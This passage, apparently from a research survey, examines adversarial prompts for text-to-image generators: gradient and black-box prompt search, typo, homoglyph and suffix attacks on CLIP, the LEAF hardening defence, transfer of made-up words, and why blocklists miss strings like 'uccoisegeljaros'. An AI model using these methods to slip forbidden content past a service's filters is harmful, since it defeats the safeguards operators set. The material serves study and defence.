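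On everyday photographs, the evolved prompts gave an average CLIP similarity of 0.83 with FLUX.2, compared with 0.73 for PEZ. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PEZ, because Buchnick and colleagues note that the older methods were built around other generators. A more informative comparison is with a simpler method, which scored 0.79 by having the same vision-language model write 60 descriptions at once and keeping the best. People comparing the two sets of pictures preferred the evolved prompts in 521 of 956 cases, or 54.5%. By the CLIP scores, better descriptions account for about 0.06 of the improvement over PEZ and the search for about 0.04.

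A prompt cannot completely determine a picture, because the generator also starts from random noise. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same recovered prompt can match its target well or poorly depending on the noise. Its method therefore recovers the noise too, by running the generator's steps backwards from the target. This helps to reproduce a particular photograph but is unnecessary for generating just any picture of a butterfly.

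There is now little reason to search for gibberish if the aim is to reproduce a picture, so there is less evidence about gibberish in the newest generators. Searched gibberish might work on them too, because several use large language models to encode the prompt, and Cherepanova and Zou's strings worked on language models from 2023. But a string that controls the text a language model writes may not control the embeddings it passes to an image model.

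### Searched and hand-built strings compared

| | Macaronic string made by hand | Gradient search (PEZ) | Black-box search (TuRBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A subject with suitable words in several languages | A particular picture or caption | A class that a classifier recognises |
| Access | The generator's text box | The weights of CLIP's two encoders | The generator's pictures, a classifier and some set of token vectors |
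| Cost | A few minutes with a dictionary | 3,000 updates, with no pictures to generate | Up to 5,000 prompts, with pictures for each |
| Appearance | One long, foreign-looking word | Real words, fragments and symbols | A few unrelated words or fragments |
| Measured success | None | Average similarity of 0.60 to 0.71 | 18.5% of single classes, 42.0% of broader ones |

Gradient search is the most precise of the three methods, since it can target a whole scene instead of one noun. It also takes fairly little computation, because it generates no pictures. Black-box search takes much more. At five pictures per prompt, a search that uses all its allotted prompts generates 25,000 pictures for one class, which would be slow on a private computer and expensive on a paid service.

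Strings found by automatic search don't necessarily hide their subject better than made-up words do. Unless someone excludes words that reveal the subject, the search will use them, and a reader who sees "campfire" can probably guess what the picture will show. The made-up word *farpapmaripterling* reveals less and fits into an ordinary English sentence, whereas a row of fragments and stray punctuation is conspicuous to people and to any filter that looks for improbable text.

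## Small spelling changes and text encoders trained to withstand them

Most of the odd strings that people type into image generators are probably spelling mistakes. Unlike a made-up word, a misspelled prompt has a correct version, so researchers can measure how much the error changes the image and train a text encoder to treat the misspelling like the correct version. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this training for CLIP in 2025 with LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). It makes CLIP less sensitive to small spelling errors but probably does little about made-up words.

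### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two words is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. "Robin" is three edits from "rabbit": replace "o" with "a", insert a second "b" and replace "n" with "t". The typo "brid" is two edits from "bird", because swapping two letters does not count as a single edit.

A program can find the distance without trying every sequence of edits. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other:

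D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

The three options stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and replacing or keeping one. The cost c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they differ. The table starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last entry is the distance between the whole strings.

An edit that looks trivial to a person can change most of what the encoder receives. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example of byte pair encoding (BPE), four merges turn "lower" into two tokens, "low" and "er". If someone types a zero for the "o", the pair "lo" never occurs, so BPE cannot build "low" and splits "l0wer" into "l", "0", "w" and "er". The encoder then has to identify the word from fragments that occur in many unrelated words.

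The resulting shift can be large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits to captions of everyday photographs, using the CLIP text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. One edit reduced the average cosine similarity between the original and altered captions to 0.56, and two edits to 0.33.

Some edits produce another real word, as with "boat" and "goat". In trials, an unrestricted search turned "bear" into "beer", "bananas" into "bandanas" and "wave" into "pave". To make the test fair, the researchers adopted a rule from earlier work by Chanakya and colleagues that forbids edits that create new English words. Their program counts the dictionary words before and after an edit and accepts the edit only if the number falls. Changing "bear" to "beer" leaves the count the same, so the program rejects it, but it accepts "bexr". The rule depends on which words the dictionary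 contains, and "grads" got through as a misspelling of "grass" because it was not listed.

### Five characters at the end of a prompt

The first studies of small text changes in image generators used models from 2022, so their numbers are out of date. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) added a five-character "word" to the end of the prompt. They chose the characters to make the new prompt's embedding as different as possible from the original's. The search required access to CLIP's text encoder but did not require generating any images.

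They tested 20 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten pictures per prompt, and measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original prompt:

| Suffix | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Five random characters | 0.271 |
| Greedy choice of characters | 0.255 |
| Gradient search | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate suffixes, changes them at random and favours the best ones in each round. Random characters did hardly any harm, so the damage came from the search rather than from gibberish alone.

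Adding one of the suffixes, which began with *E$9*, to the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced robots. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into WALL-E, the robot from the film of that name. But adding only "E" or "WALLE" did not change the picture, and writing "wall-E" only occasionally produced something like a robot. The average similarity was 0.293 for the plain prompt, between 0.285 and 0.297 for these three alternatives, and 0.217 for the full suffix. The film title may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the robots.

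This suffix behaved much like a made-up word, since a few meaningless characters introduced a definite subject. However, the robots were accidental, because the search was designed only to move away from the original prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to erase one thing from a picture and leave the rest alone. They had ChatGPT write ten short scenes that ended with the thing to be erased. For each scene, they subtracted the embedding without that ending from the embedding with it, then kept the dimensions in which all ten differences had the same sign. They searched for a suffix that changed the prompt's embedding in those dimensions. In one example, the bicycle disappeared but the brick wall remained. The pictures' average similarity to the thing being erased fell from 0.229 to 0.186. They call this a targeted attack, though removing a chosen thing is probably easier than making one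 appear.

### Typing errors and words that sound alike

A suffix full of symbols is not a mistake that anyone would make by accident. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, used three kinds of change that they considered more realistic. They illustrated them with the sentence "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky":

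| Kind of error | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Typing | "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" |
| Look-alike | "A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky" |
| Sound-alike | "A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY" |

The attack was black-box. It first left out one word of the prompt at a time and generated pictures to see which words mattered most. It then tried five random errors in the most important word and kept the version whose pictures differed most from the originals. It repeated this with the next word until the difference was large enough. It compared whole sets of pictures because even two pictures from the same prompt differ.

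Gao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 100 prompts from each of four sources. For photo captions from the SBU Corpus, one of the sources, the CLIP score (here the cosine similarity multiplied by 100) was 25.0 before the attack. Typing errors lowered it to 19.7 with an average of 3.0 edits, and look-alikes lowered it to 19.0 with 2.4. Sound-alikes lowered it to 18.9 but needed 5.9 edits.

Three people also rated how well the pictures matched the original prompts, and an attack counted as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. Across the sources and kinds of error, the success rates ranged from 76% to 86% with one measure of the difference between pictures and from 70% to 84% with another. The paper's summary reports a rate of at least 75%, which is true only for the first measure.

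These figures are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary typos. The search targets the most important words and keeps the most damaging of several errors, whereas a person's typos can fall anywhere. On the SBU captions, random errors in every word did less damage than the search could do. *ProTIP* (2024) notes that earlier studies measured the worst case, and proposes estimating how likely a random error is to change the picture.

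Some of the edits, such as "read" for "red", would also fail the dictionary rule. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, likewise objects that many of the study's edits change the meaning of the prompt. Other edits, such as "SKY" for "sky", have no effect because CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case and so produces the same tokens.

Gao and colleagues argue that their attack misleads the image model as well as the text encoder, because some edits changed the pictures more than they changed the prompt's embedding. That is possible, since the embedding they measured is a single vector for the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion uses one vector per token. But their evidence is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about which kind of attack had the steeper trend. Either way, the prompt affects the image model only through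 the encoder's output, so the encoder is a sensible place for a defence.

### Letters from other alphabets

The Latin letter A, the Greek capital alpha and the Cyrillic A look identical in most fonts, but computers store them as three different characters. Look-alikes of this kind are called homoglyphs. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) found that homoglyphs in a prompt can shift the whole picture towards the culture that uses their script.

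DALL-E 2 produced cities in various styles for the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". When a Greek alpha replaced the first letter, all four pictures showed Greek-looking cities, two of which resembled Athens. With the Scandinavian letter Å, which is easier to notice, the cities stood by the water, like Bergen or Trondheim. In prompts about people, single characters from other scripts led to pictures with cultural stereotypes.

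To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Struppek and colleagues used prompts such as "A small # town". They generated pictures with the # removed and with a homoglyph in its place. They then compared both sets with a prompt that named the culture, in this case "A small Greek town":

Relative Bias = average of [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

Here z is the prompt that names the culture, x is a picture made without the homoglyph, x̃ is one made with it, and S is CLIP's cosine similarity. In a hypothetical example, if the similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.25, the Relative Bias would be 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected pictures of buildings, while a Korean one strongly affected pictures of people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect overall. Longer prompts could weaken or completely hide these effects.

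The explanation resembles the one for macaronic strings. Captions with Greek letters probably tend to accompany pictures of Greece, so CLIP learns the association. Struppek and colleagues tested this on the text encoder alone by checking whether words for a culture lie closer to characters from its script than to Latin characters. The gap was statistically significant for all five scripts they tested, ranging from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. They also subtracted the embeddings of Latin characters from those of Korean or Arabic ones and added the difference to the embedding of an English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the corresponding culture, although the prompt contained no foreign characters.

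A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association. When a script appears in training captions on every subject, a model is less likely to associate a single letter with the place where the script is used. But Struppek and colleagues checked only this model's embeddings, so pictures generated with it might still change.

They then retrained the ordinary encoder to ignore the homoglyphs. They kept a frozen copy of the original, E, and adjusted a second copy, E′, to minimise

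L = −sim(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ sim(E(y), E′(y ⊕ h))

averaged over batches of prompts z and y. The first term keeps ordinary prompts where they were. In the second term, y ⊕ h is a prompt in which a homoglyph h has replaced one Latin letter, and the new encoder has to place it where the frozen one places the normal spelling. After 500 training steps with five homoglyphs, nearly all of the cultural shift was gone. The FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, hardly changed (17.05 before and 17.22 after).

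This works only for the characters on the list. Struppek and colleagues also note that some users may want the effect, because a letter from their own script can move a model away from its Western defaults.

### How LEAF trains the encoder

LEAF applies the same idea to any small edit. Its training objective is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′ᵢ)‖²

f₀ is the original, frozen CLIP text encoder, and f_θ is the copy being trained. The maximum is over all altered captions S′ᵢ that are within k edits of the clean caption Sᵢ and satisfy the dictionary rule. The program therefore searches for the misspelling whose embedding is furthest from the clean one, and training moves that embedding closer to the clean one.

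Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen encoder gives "bird" the vector (4, 3). The copy gives *birdd* the vector (4, 1) and *bxrd* the vector (1, 7). Their squared distances from (4, 3) are 0² + 2² = 4 and 3² + 4² = 25, so the program trains on *bxrd*. If training moves that vector to (3, 3), the squared distance falls to 1.

The new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's output, so an image model trained with the original can use the new one without further training.

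Finding the worst edit for every caption would take too long. A caption of 40 characters has 81 places for an edit, counting the characters themselves and the gaps around them. With an alphabet of, say, 100 characters, that makes about 8,100 possible edits. LEAF tries far fewer, in two steps:

1. It picks 50 places at random, puts a space in each one in turn, and keeps the place where the space moves the embedding furthest.
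2. It tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.

LEAF's attack takes 100 evaluations per caption whatever the caption's length, so the program can process many captions in parallel. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared training on it with training on Charmer, an attack from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) that searches the places and characters more thoroughly. On a small version of CLIP, LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack a batch of 128 captions, while the fastest version of Charmer took 15.2 seconds and a stronger one took 118.2. The encoder trained with LEAF resisted later attacks almost as well (59.8%) as those trained with either version of Charmer (60.2%).

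For the main experiments, they trained on 80,000 captions for 30 rounds, with one edit per caption. The dictionary rule turned out to matter for training as well as for testing:

| Training | News sentences classified correctly after one edit | Unaltered photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| LEAF without the dictionary rule | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| LEAF with the dictionary rule | 63.2% | 72.6% |

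CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a bear". Without the rule against changes that produce another real word, training sometimes teaches the encoder to treat "beer" as a misspelling of "bear". When this happens with enough words, the captions for different classes move closer together, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues found when they measured the distances between ten classes. With the rule, the encoder is about three points less resistant to misspellings but avoids most of the damage to its performance on ordinary tasks.

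A version of LEAF that made random edits instead of searching for harmful ones raised the score on altered news from 44.5% to 54.4%. That is about half of the total improvement, so much of the benefit comes simply from training the encoder on misspelled captions.

### How much the training helps

To classify news with CLIP, Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose a picture to represent each topic, such as sport or finance, and assigned each sentence to the picture with the closest embedding. The Charmer attack then searched for an edit to the sentence that would make CLIP choose the wrong picture. LEAF raised accuracy under this attack from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the detailed results) with an image encoder already hardened against altered pictures, and from 44.7% to 60.1% with the ordinary one.

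The encoder is still far from immune. It classified 78.0% of unaltered sentences correctly, and a single well-chosen edit lowered that by about 15 points. On short film reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative, one edit reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 23.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The original encoder's accuracy after one edit was only 6.8%. The researchers didn't apply the dictionary rule in these tests, so some of the edits may have changed the meaning.

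In a test of image search, the attack altered 1,000 queries to make them resemble an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". After two edits, the original ViT-L/14 (the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses) put the right picture first for 30.7% of the queries, and the hardened version for 40.2%. Without edits, the original scored 49.1% and the hardened version 48.7%. Hardening a larger CLIP model lowered its score on unedited queries more, from 60.6% to 56.0%.

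The effect on generated pictures is smaller than the effect on embeddings. The next table gives the CLIP score between the original caption and the picture, with a new attack against each encoder:

| Edits | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, LEAF | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
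| 2 | 24.7 | 27.1 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

LEAF replaced both text encoders in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. This barely affected results on clean prompts and prevented roughly a quarter to a third of the drop in the score under attack. For comparison, when captions had two edits, LEAF's encoder raised the similarity between the clean and altered captions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.33 to 0.73. LEAF's training loss may explain part of this gap, because it corrects one vector for the whole caption, while the image model uses the vectors of the individual tokens.

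The difference is clearer in individual pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original encoder drew a footballer for "A big burly griezly bear is show with g?rass in the background". This may be because *griezly* begins like the name of the French footballer Antoine Griezmann. If so, the misspelling accidentally acted as a made-up word that triggers a visual concept, and its first few letters affected the picture more than "bear" and the rest of the caption did. With LEAF, the picture strayed less from the topic, even after the worst two edits to that caption.

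Few people would type "g?rass", so these results mostly concern deliberate attacks. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) applies more everyday changes to image search queries, including typing errors, different capitalisation, synonyms and shortening. LEAF does not train on such rewordings, so it may not help with them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used PEZ, the gradient search by Wen and colleagues, to reconstruct 100 captions from their embeddings. They recovered 46.4% of the words with the hardened ViT-L/14 and 34.4% with the original, though the word order was still mostly wrong. The hardened encoder likely did better because fewer unrelated fragments have embeddings close to a caption's.

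### What LEAF does to nonce strings

LEAF can recover a known word from a slight misspelling, but most nonce strings are not slight misspellings of known words. Millière's *uccoisegeljaros* is 12 edits from "birds", whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained mainly with one edit and tested with no more than five. More importantly, a made-up word has no correct spelling that could serve as the target.

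The dictionary rule makes the method even less relevant to made-up words. If *uccoisegeljaros* were a whole caption in the training data, the program would reject every edit, because the string contains no English words and no edit could reduce their number. It would then train on the unaltered string, and the loss would pull the new encoder's output towards that of the original CLIP. If the string produced birds before, training would therefore tend to preserve the effect. In a sentence such as "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", the program could misspell "eating" but would reject an edit inside either made-up word.

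LEAF might affect strings that closely resemble a real word differently. *Donudo*, which Alper and Averbuch-Elor's matching program linked to "doughnut", is only two edits from "donut", so LEAF might move it closer to that word and make it produce doughnuts more reliably. It might do the same for ordinary misspellings, which would help people who type badly but cause problems for a service that relies on a blocklist. *Buterfly* would still not match the entry for "butterfly", but the image generator would be more likely to draw a butterfly. Such a service would have more reason to correct the spelling before it checks the prompt.

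In the reconstruction test, automatic search with the hardened ViT-L/14 reached an average similarity of 0.95 to the original captions, compared with 0.89 with the ordinary encoder. This suggests that an optimiser can build text that is closer to its target when the encoder is hardened. The results for larger hardened models still contained fragments like *jrnotified*, but they also contained more of the caption's real words, so a reader or a filter would recognise the text more easily.

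Nobody appears to have tested LEAF on made-up words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it only on CLIP encoders, so it is also unclear how well it would work for newer generators that use a large language model to process the prompt. Later work on hardening CLIP doesn't always involve the text encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for instance, is about retraining the image encoder to withstand small changes to pixels.

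A first test would take little work, because the LEAF encoders are public and one of them fits Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model in which Fraser's *skogum* consistently produced forests. An experimenter could generate 20 pictures each for *skogum*, "forest" and the misspelling *fprest*, once with the original encoder and once with LEAF. If LEAF corrects only small misspellings, *fprest* should produce more forests than with the original encoder, and *skogum* about as many. If *skogum* stopped producing forests, the training would have weakened associations it was not designed to affect, and the test would be worth repeating with macaronic words.

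## Why a string works in one model and fails in another

A made-up word is more useful to an attacker, and more interesting to a researcher, if it transfers to other models. Millière gave some of his DALL-E 2 strings to DALL-E mini as well, with mixed results:

| String | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 drew | DALL-E mini drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| *maripofarterling* | Butterflies | Butterflies | Butterflies |
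| *farpapmaripterling* | Butterflies | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| *voiscellpajaraux* | Birds | Birds | Houses |
| *eidelucertlagarzard* | Lizards | Lizards | Houses |
| *Beaussoncour* | A French place | A historic French town | French portraits in a 17th-century style |

He found it noteworthy that any strings worked in both models, which share little besides their names. DALL-E mini is not a diffusion model, was trained on different data, and uses the tokenizer of the language model BART. Any of these differences could explain the failures.

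### Pieces, overall look or neither

According to Millière, DALL-E 2 responded to the pieces of *voiscellpajaraux*, while DALL-E mini responded to its French look. *Beaussoncour* fits this explanation well, since the two models drew different subjects but both sets of pictures were French.

The lizard string fits less well. *Voiscellpajaraux* ends like a French plural, but the only French piece of *eidelucertlagarzard* is *zard*, and the whole string looks no more French than German or Spanish. A simpler explanation is that DALL-E mini tended to draw houses when it could not interpret a prompt, which would explain why two strings with different intended subjects gave the same result.

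Midjourney, for example, has ten default images that recur across unrelated prompts. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* identified them by testing version 6.1 with 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, Finnish words and garbled words such as *tractoajrte*. One of the images showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common motifs, and earlier versions often defaulted to butterflies.

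Birds and butterflies are also the subjects of the best-known made-up words. If a made-up word for birds produces a bird in Midjourney, the image may therefore be the model's default for nonsense text. The only way to tell is to test how often random strings produce birds in the same model.

The default images were partly a product of the method. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so every picture started from the same noise, and changing the seed changed which default image appeared. But they also analysed 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had generated from short prompts, mostly with random seeds, and about 5% belonged to groups of similar pictures from dissimilar prompts. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 also shared very similar default images, so a string could seem to transfer between them when both were only producing a default image.

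### The tokenizer

If the tokenizer is responsible, a string should transfer when both models' tokenizers split it into similar pieces. CLIP and BART both use byte pair encoding (BPE), but CLIP's tokenizer marks the end of a word and BART's marks the space before it. This might matter for the two butterfly strings. *Maripofarterling* starts with the first six letters of *mariposa*, while *Farpapmaripterling* has only the first five, in the middle. BART's tokenizer may therefore recover more of *mariposa* from *Maripofarterling*, the string that worked. This is only a guess based on two strings, but anyone could check it in minutes because both tokenizers are public.

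The same pair is weak evidence against the idea that pieces from more languages make a string stronger. The string that worked in both models has pieces from three languages, and the one that failed in DALL-E mini has pieces from four.

The string *wtxmtb* is a better candidate for a pure tokenizer effect. It was the only string of consonants to get a perfect consistency score in Fraser's experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser suspects that CLIP's tokenizer splits it into tokens that lead to one kind of picture. If so, the string should lose its effect in a model with a different tokenizer. He tested no other model, and lists SDXL, FLUX, DALL-E 3 and the T5 text encoder as open cases.

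The tokenizer can't fully explain why a string works in one model and fails in another, because it only splits the string into pieces. Two models can split a string identically and still have learned different things about the pieces.

### The languages in the captions

A macaronic string should fail in a model that never learned the languages its pieces come from, and so should the whole foreign words. If DALL-E mini drew no butterflies for *farfalla* or *papillon*, that would largely explain why it drew mushrooms for the macaronic string, but Millière doesn't report trying the words separately.

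Even whole words can fail, as they did in the Midjourney study. The Finnish word *kinkku* ("ham") and the Tagalog word *aso* ("dog") both produced default images, so a made-up word containing *kinkku* would be unlikely to produce ham. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, the Swedish word for "forest" inside *skogum* was enough to produce forests. These examples don't show how well either model handles a whole language, especially since the Midjourney study used words chosen for being rare in public caption collections.

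Macaronic words may transfer to multilingual models better than imitation place names do. Training on more languages should help a model recognise pieces such as *uccelli*, but it may also weaken the link between a string's look and a country. Similarly, the multilingual version of CLIP showed no significant link between letters from other alphabets and a culture.

### When a language model reads the prompt

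CLIP learns directly which strings accompany which pictures. T5 learns from text alone, so the image model has to learn from its own captioned training images which T5 vectors correspond to birds, for example. A made-up word can work only if T5 gives it vectors similar to those of words the image model knows. T5's training text was almost entirely English, so made-up words built from Italian and Spanish pieces should be less effective.

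Alper and Averbuch-Elor came closest to testing this when they also tried their sharp-sounding and round-sounding words on DeepFloyd-IF, a generator that uses T5. It scored 63%, compared with 74% for Stable Diffusion 2, but with only one image per word instead of 50. Kandinsky, which uses a multilingual CLIP encoder, scored 59%, also with one image per word, so DeepFloyd-IF's lower score is not evidence that T5 was the cause.

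Many newer generators still partly use CLIP. According to Spingarn and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 receives CLIP's vectors for the individual tokens as well as T5's. FLUX.1 receives only a single summary vector from CLIP, and the small version of FLUX.2 that they tested receives nothing from it. If the 2022 strings depended on what CLIP had learned, their effect should be weaker in FLUX.1 than in Stable Diffusion 3, and weakest in the small FLUX.2.

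Replacing CLIP with a large language model may also make individual tokens less important. When Spingarn and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with averages that carried no context, the generators did not all suffer equally. These are the CLIP scores for how well the pictures matched prompts from GenEval, a standard test set:

| Generator | Main text encoder | Full output | Each token averaged separately | Each word averaged at its position |
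|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5 and two CLIP encoders | 33.4 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| FLUX.1 | T5 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| FLUX.2 | Qwen3 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 |

FLUX.2 lost 5.7 points when it had only separate tokens, over three times as much as the others. This suggests that more of the useful information from its Qwen3 encoder lies in how the encoder combines the tokens. Knowing which pieces a made-up word contains would therefore be less useful for predicting what FLUX.2 will draw. However, the test used ordinary prompts rather than made-up words, and FLUX.2 also has a different image model from the others.

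The image model can matter even when the encoder stays the same. Older versions of Stable Diffusion, up to SDXL, use a network called a U-Net, while the three generators in the table use transformers. Spingarn and colleagues trained one of each type with the same frozen T5 encoder and gave them an average for each word at its position in place of the encoder's full output. A judging model rated the transformer's pictures at least as good as those from the full output 68% of the time, but the U-Net's only 26% of the time. U-Nets seem to depend more on how the encoder adjusts each word to its neighbours. A made-up word that works alone in both types of model could therefore behave differently in each when it is part of a sentence.

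In encoders that process characters or bytes instead of tokens, letters on either side of a join can't merge into one token and break up the pieces, so it should matter less where the inventor cut the original words. The encoder would still have to associate a fragment such as *pajar* with birds, and there seem to be no published results on whether it does.

In other recent systems, such as the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025, one model both processes the prompt and produces the picture. Training on pictures can then change how the model handles text, which is impossible with a frozen encoder. Such a model may also have learned enough languages to recognize *uccoisegeljaros* as a jumble of words for birds. Or it might treat the string as a name and write it on a shop sign, since these models can draw legible text. It is hard to predict from results on CLIP which of these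 will happen.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Millière noticed that some strings worked in DALL-E 2 but failed in DALL-E mini, while the reverse did not seem to happen. He conjectured that larger models trained on more data are more susceptible because they learn stronger associations between word fragments and images across languages.

The one-way pattern could easily come from how Millière chose the strings. Suppose two models of the same size each respond to half of all macaronic strings, independently of each other. If someone keeps ten strings that work in model A, about five will fail in model B and none will fail in A. Model A then looks more susceptible, but starting with model B would have given the opposite result. Millière doesn't say how he selected his strings, but nearly all his examples worked in DALL-E 2. A fair comparison would also include strings developed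 on DALL-E mini.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor's scores for text encoders on the same sharp and round words give some indirect evidence about size (guessing would score 50%):

| Text encoder | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SALBERT | 2 million | 50% |
| SMiniLM | 33 million | 53% |
| SDRoBERTa | 82 million | 74% |
| SMPNet | 109 million | 76% |
| CLIP | 340 million | 77% |

The score rises sharply between 33 and 82 million parameters and hardly changes after that. This looks more like a minimum size for susceptibility than a steady increase with size. But the encoders also differ in design and training data, and only CLIP learned from pictures. Sound symbolism also has a much weaker effect than a string that reliably produces butterflies. The T5 encoder in Stable Diffusion 3, with about 4.7 billion parameters, is far larger than any encoder in the table.

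A larger model could be more or less susceptible to these strings, since it has probably learned more foreign words but may also be better at detecting jumbled ones. Millière's conjecture is plausible for models trained on more languages, but there is currently no good evidence that size itself makes the difference.

### When a service rewrites the prompt

Some services have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. DALL-E 3, for example, usually expands a short prompt into a detailed description. Given *farpapmaripterling*, the rewriting model might work out the meaning and write "a colourful butterfly on a flower". The picture would then show a butterfly even if the image model could do nothing with the string. The rewriting model might also drop the string, in which case an image model that would have drawn butterflies never gets the chance. (A service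 can use the same step as a defence.)

Even if the string stays intact, the added words can outweigh it. In the Midjourney study, terms that produced default images on their own had much less influence in longer prompts, where the images mostly followed the words the model recognised.

The surrounding words can also make a meaningless string look successful. The researchers took a prompt for a woman with "a black raven on top of her head" and replaced "raven" with *Greagoft*. The resulting image looked almost as if it could contain a raven, and people who saw it with the original prompt gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.9 out of 7. The prompt still contained "black" and "on top of her head", and Midjourney often put birds on women's heads anyway. Someone who had invented *Greagoft* as a word for ravens might have counted this image as a success.

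A test through a commercial service therefore measures the whole product, including any prompt rewriting, which the company can change without changing the image model. Researchers studying the model itself should run public weights on their own computers with rewriting turned off.

### A comparison across encoders

No published study appears to have systematically measured what made-up strings do in image generators from 2025 or 2026. The Midjourney study comes closest, but it only went up to version 6.1 and looked for recurring pictures instead of checking whether strings produced an intended subject.

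The famous strings would be a poor choice for testing newer models. Since 2022, *Apoploe vesrreaitais* and *Crungus* have appeared online beside the pictures they produced, so later models may have learned them as ordinary names. Fraser says that *Crungus* produced the same creature across models and platforms, but a recent model could do this because its training data included the earlier pictures. The comparison needs new strings, which a program should generate by a fixed rule without testing them on any model first.

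Stable Diffusion 3 would be especially useful for testing the effect of the text encoders, because its developers trained it to work with some of them switched off. An experimenter could generate pictures from the same strings with only the CLIP encoders and then with only T5. The image model would be the same both times, so a large difference would have to come from the encoders. Testing the strings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image as well would show whether the pattern extends to complete systems.

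Each model also needs its own baseline of random strings, with the same number of tokens as the macaronic strings. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of how vision-language models learn new names for things, used only nonce words exactly three tokens long. A comparison across encoders would have to count tokens separately for each tokenizer.

Raw success rates would be misleading, because models differ in how often they draw birds by default and how well they draw them on request. A fairer measure is

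effect = (m − r) / (e − r)

where m is the share of pictures showing the subject for the macaronic strings, r is the share for random strings and e is the share for the English word. Suppose that two models both draw birds for 50% of the macaronic pictures and 90% of the pictures for "bird". If random strings give birds 10% of the time in the first model, the effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If they do so 40% of the time in the second, it is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

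The experimenter should also use several random seeds and more than one wording. Alper and Averbuch-Elor tried nine wordings on CLIP, and the overall result for their made-up words was fairly stable, at 75% to 84%. Results for single words varied much more. In "a picture of a ... shaped object", *kiki* ranked 67 percentile points sharper than *bouba*, but in "a ... shaped item" it ranked 35 points rounder. An experimenter who used only one wording could mistake a difference like that for a difference between models.

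The effect of model size needs a separate test on models that differ in little else. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) tested sound symbolism this way on versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. For macaronic words, researchers could take public CLIP models of several sizes trained on the same captions and check how highly each one ranks "bird" among a few thousand nouns for each new bird string. This would not require generating any images. If the ranking improved steadily with size, it would be the first direct support for Millière's conjecture.

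## Checking the prompt before an image is made

A service can refuse a prompt before it uses any computing time to make a picture. The simplest checks compare letters, and more elaborate ones examine the vectors a text encoder produces. Suppose a service forbids pictures of birds and someone submits *uccoisegeljaros*, which Millière made up from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds". A good check would refuse this word without also refusing many harmless prompts.

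### Lists of forbidden words

A blocklist with the entry "bird" doesn't match *uccoisegeljaros*. Adding translations doesn't help, because the string contains only fragments of *uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*. Blocking the fragments would catch it, but would also block ordinary words that contain them, such as "success" ("ucc"), "tortoise" ("oise") and "angel" ("gel").

Blocklists also reject harmless prompts. If the program looks for the letters "bird" anywhere, it rejects "ladybird", a beetle. If it looks only for the whole word, it lets "birds" through unless the list also includes the plural.

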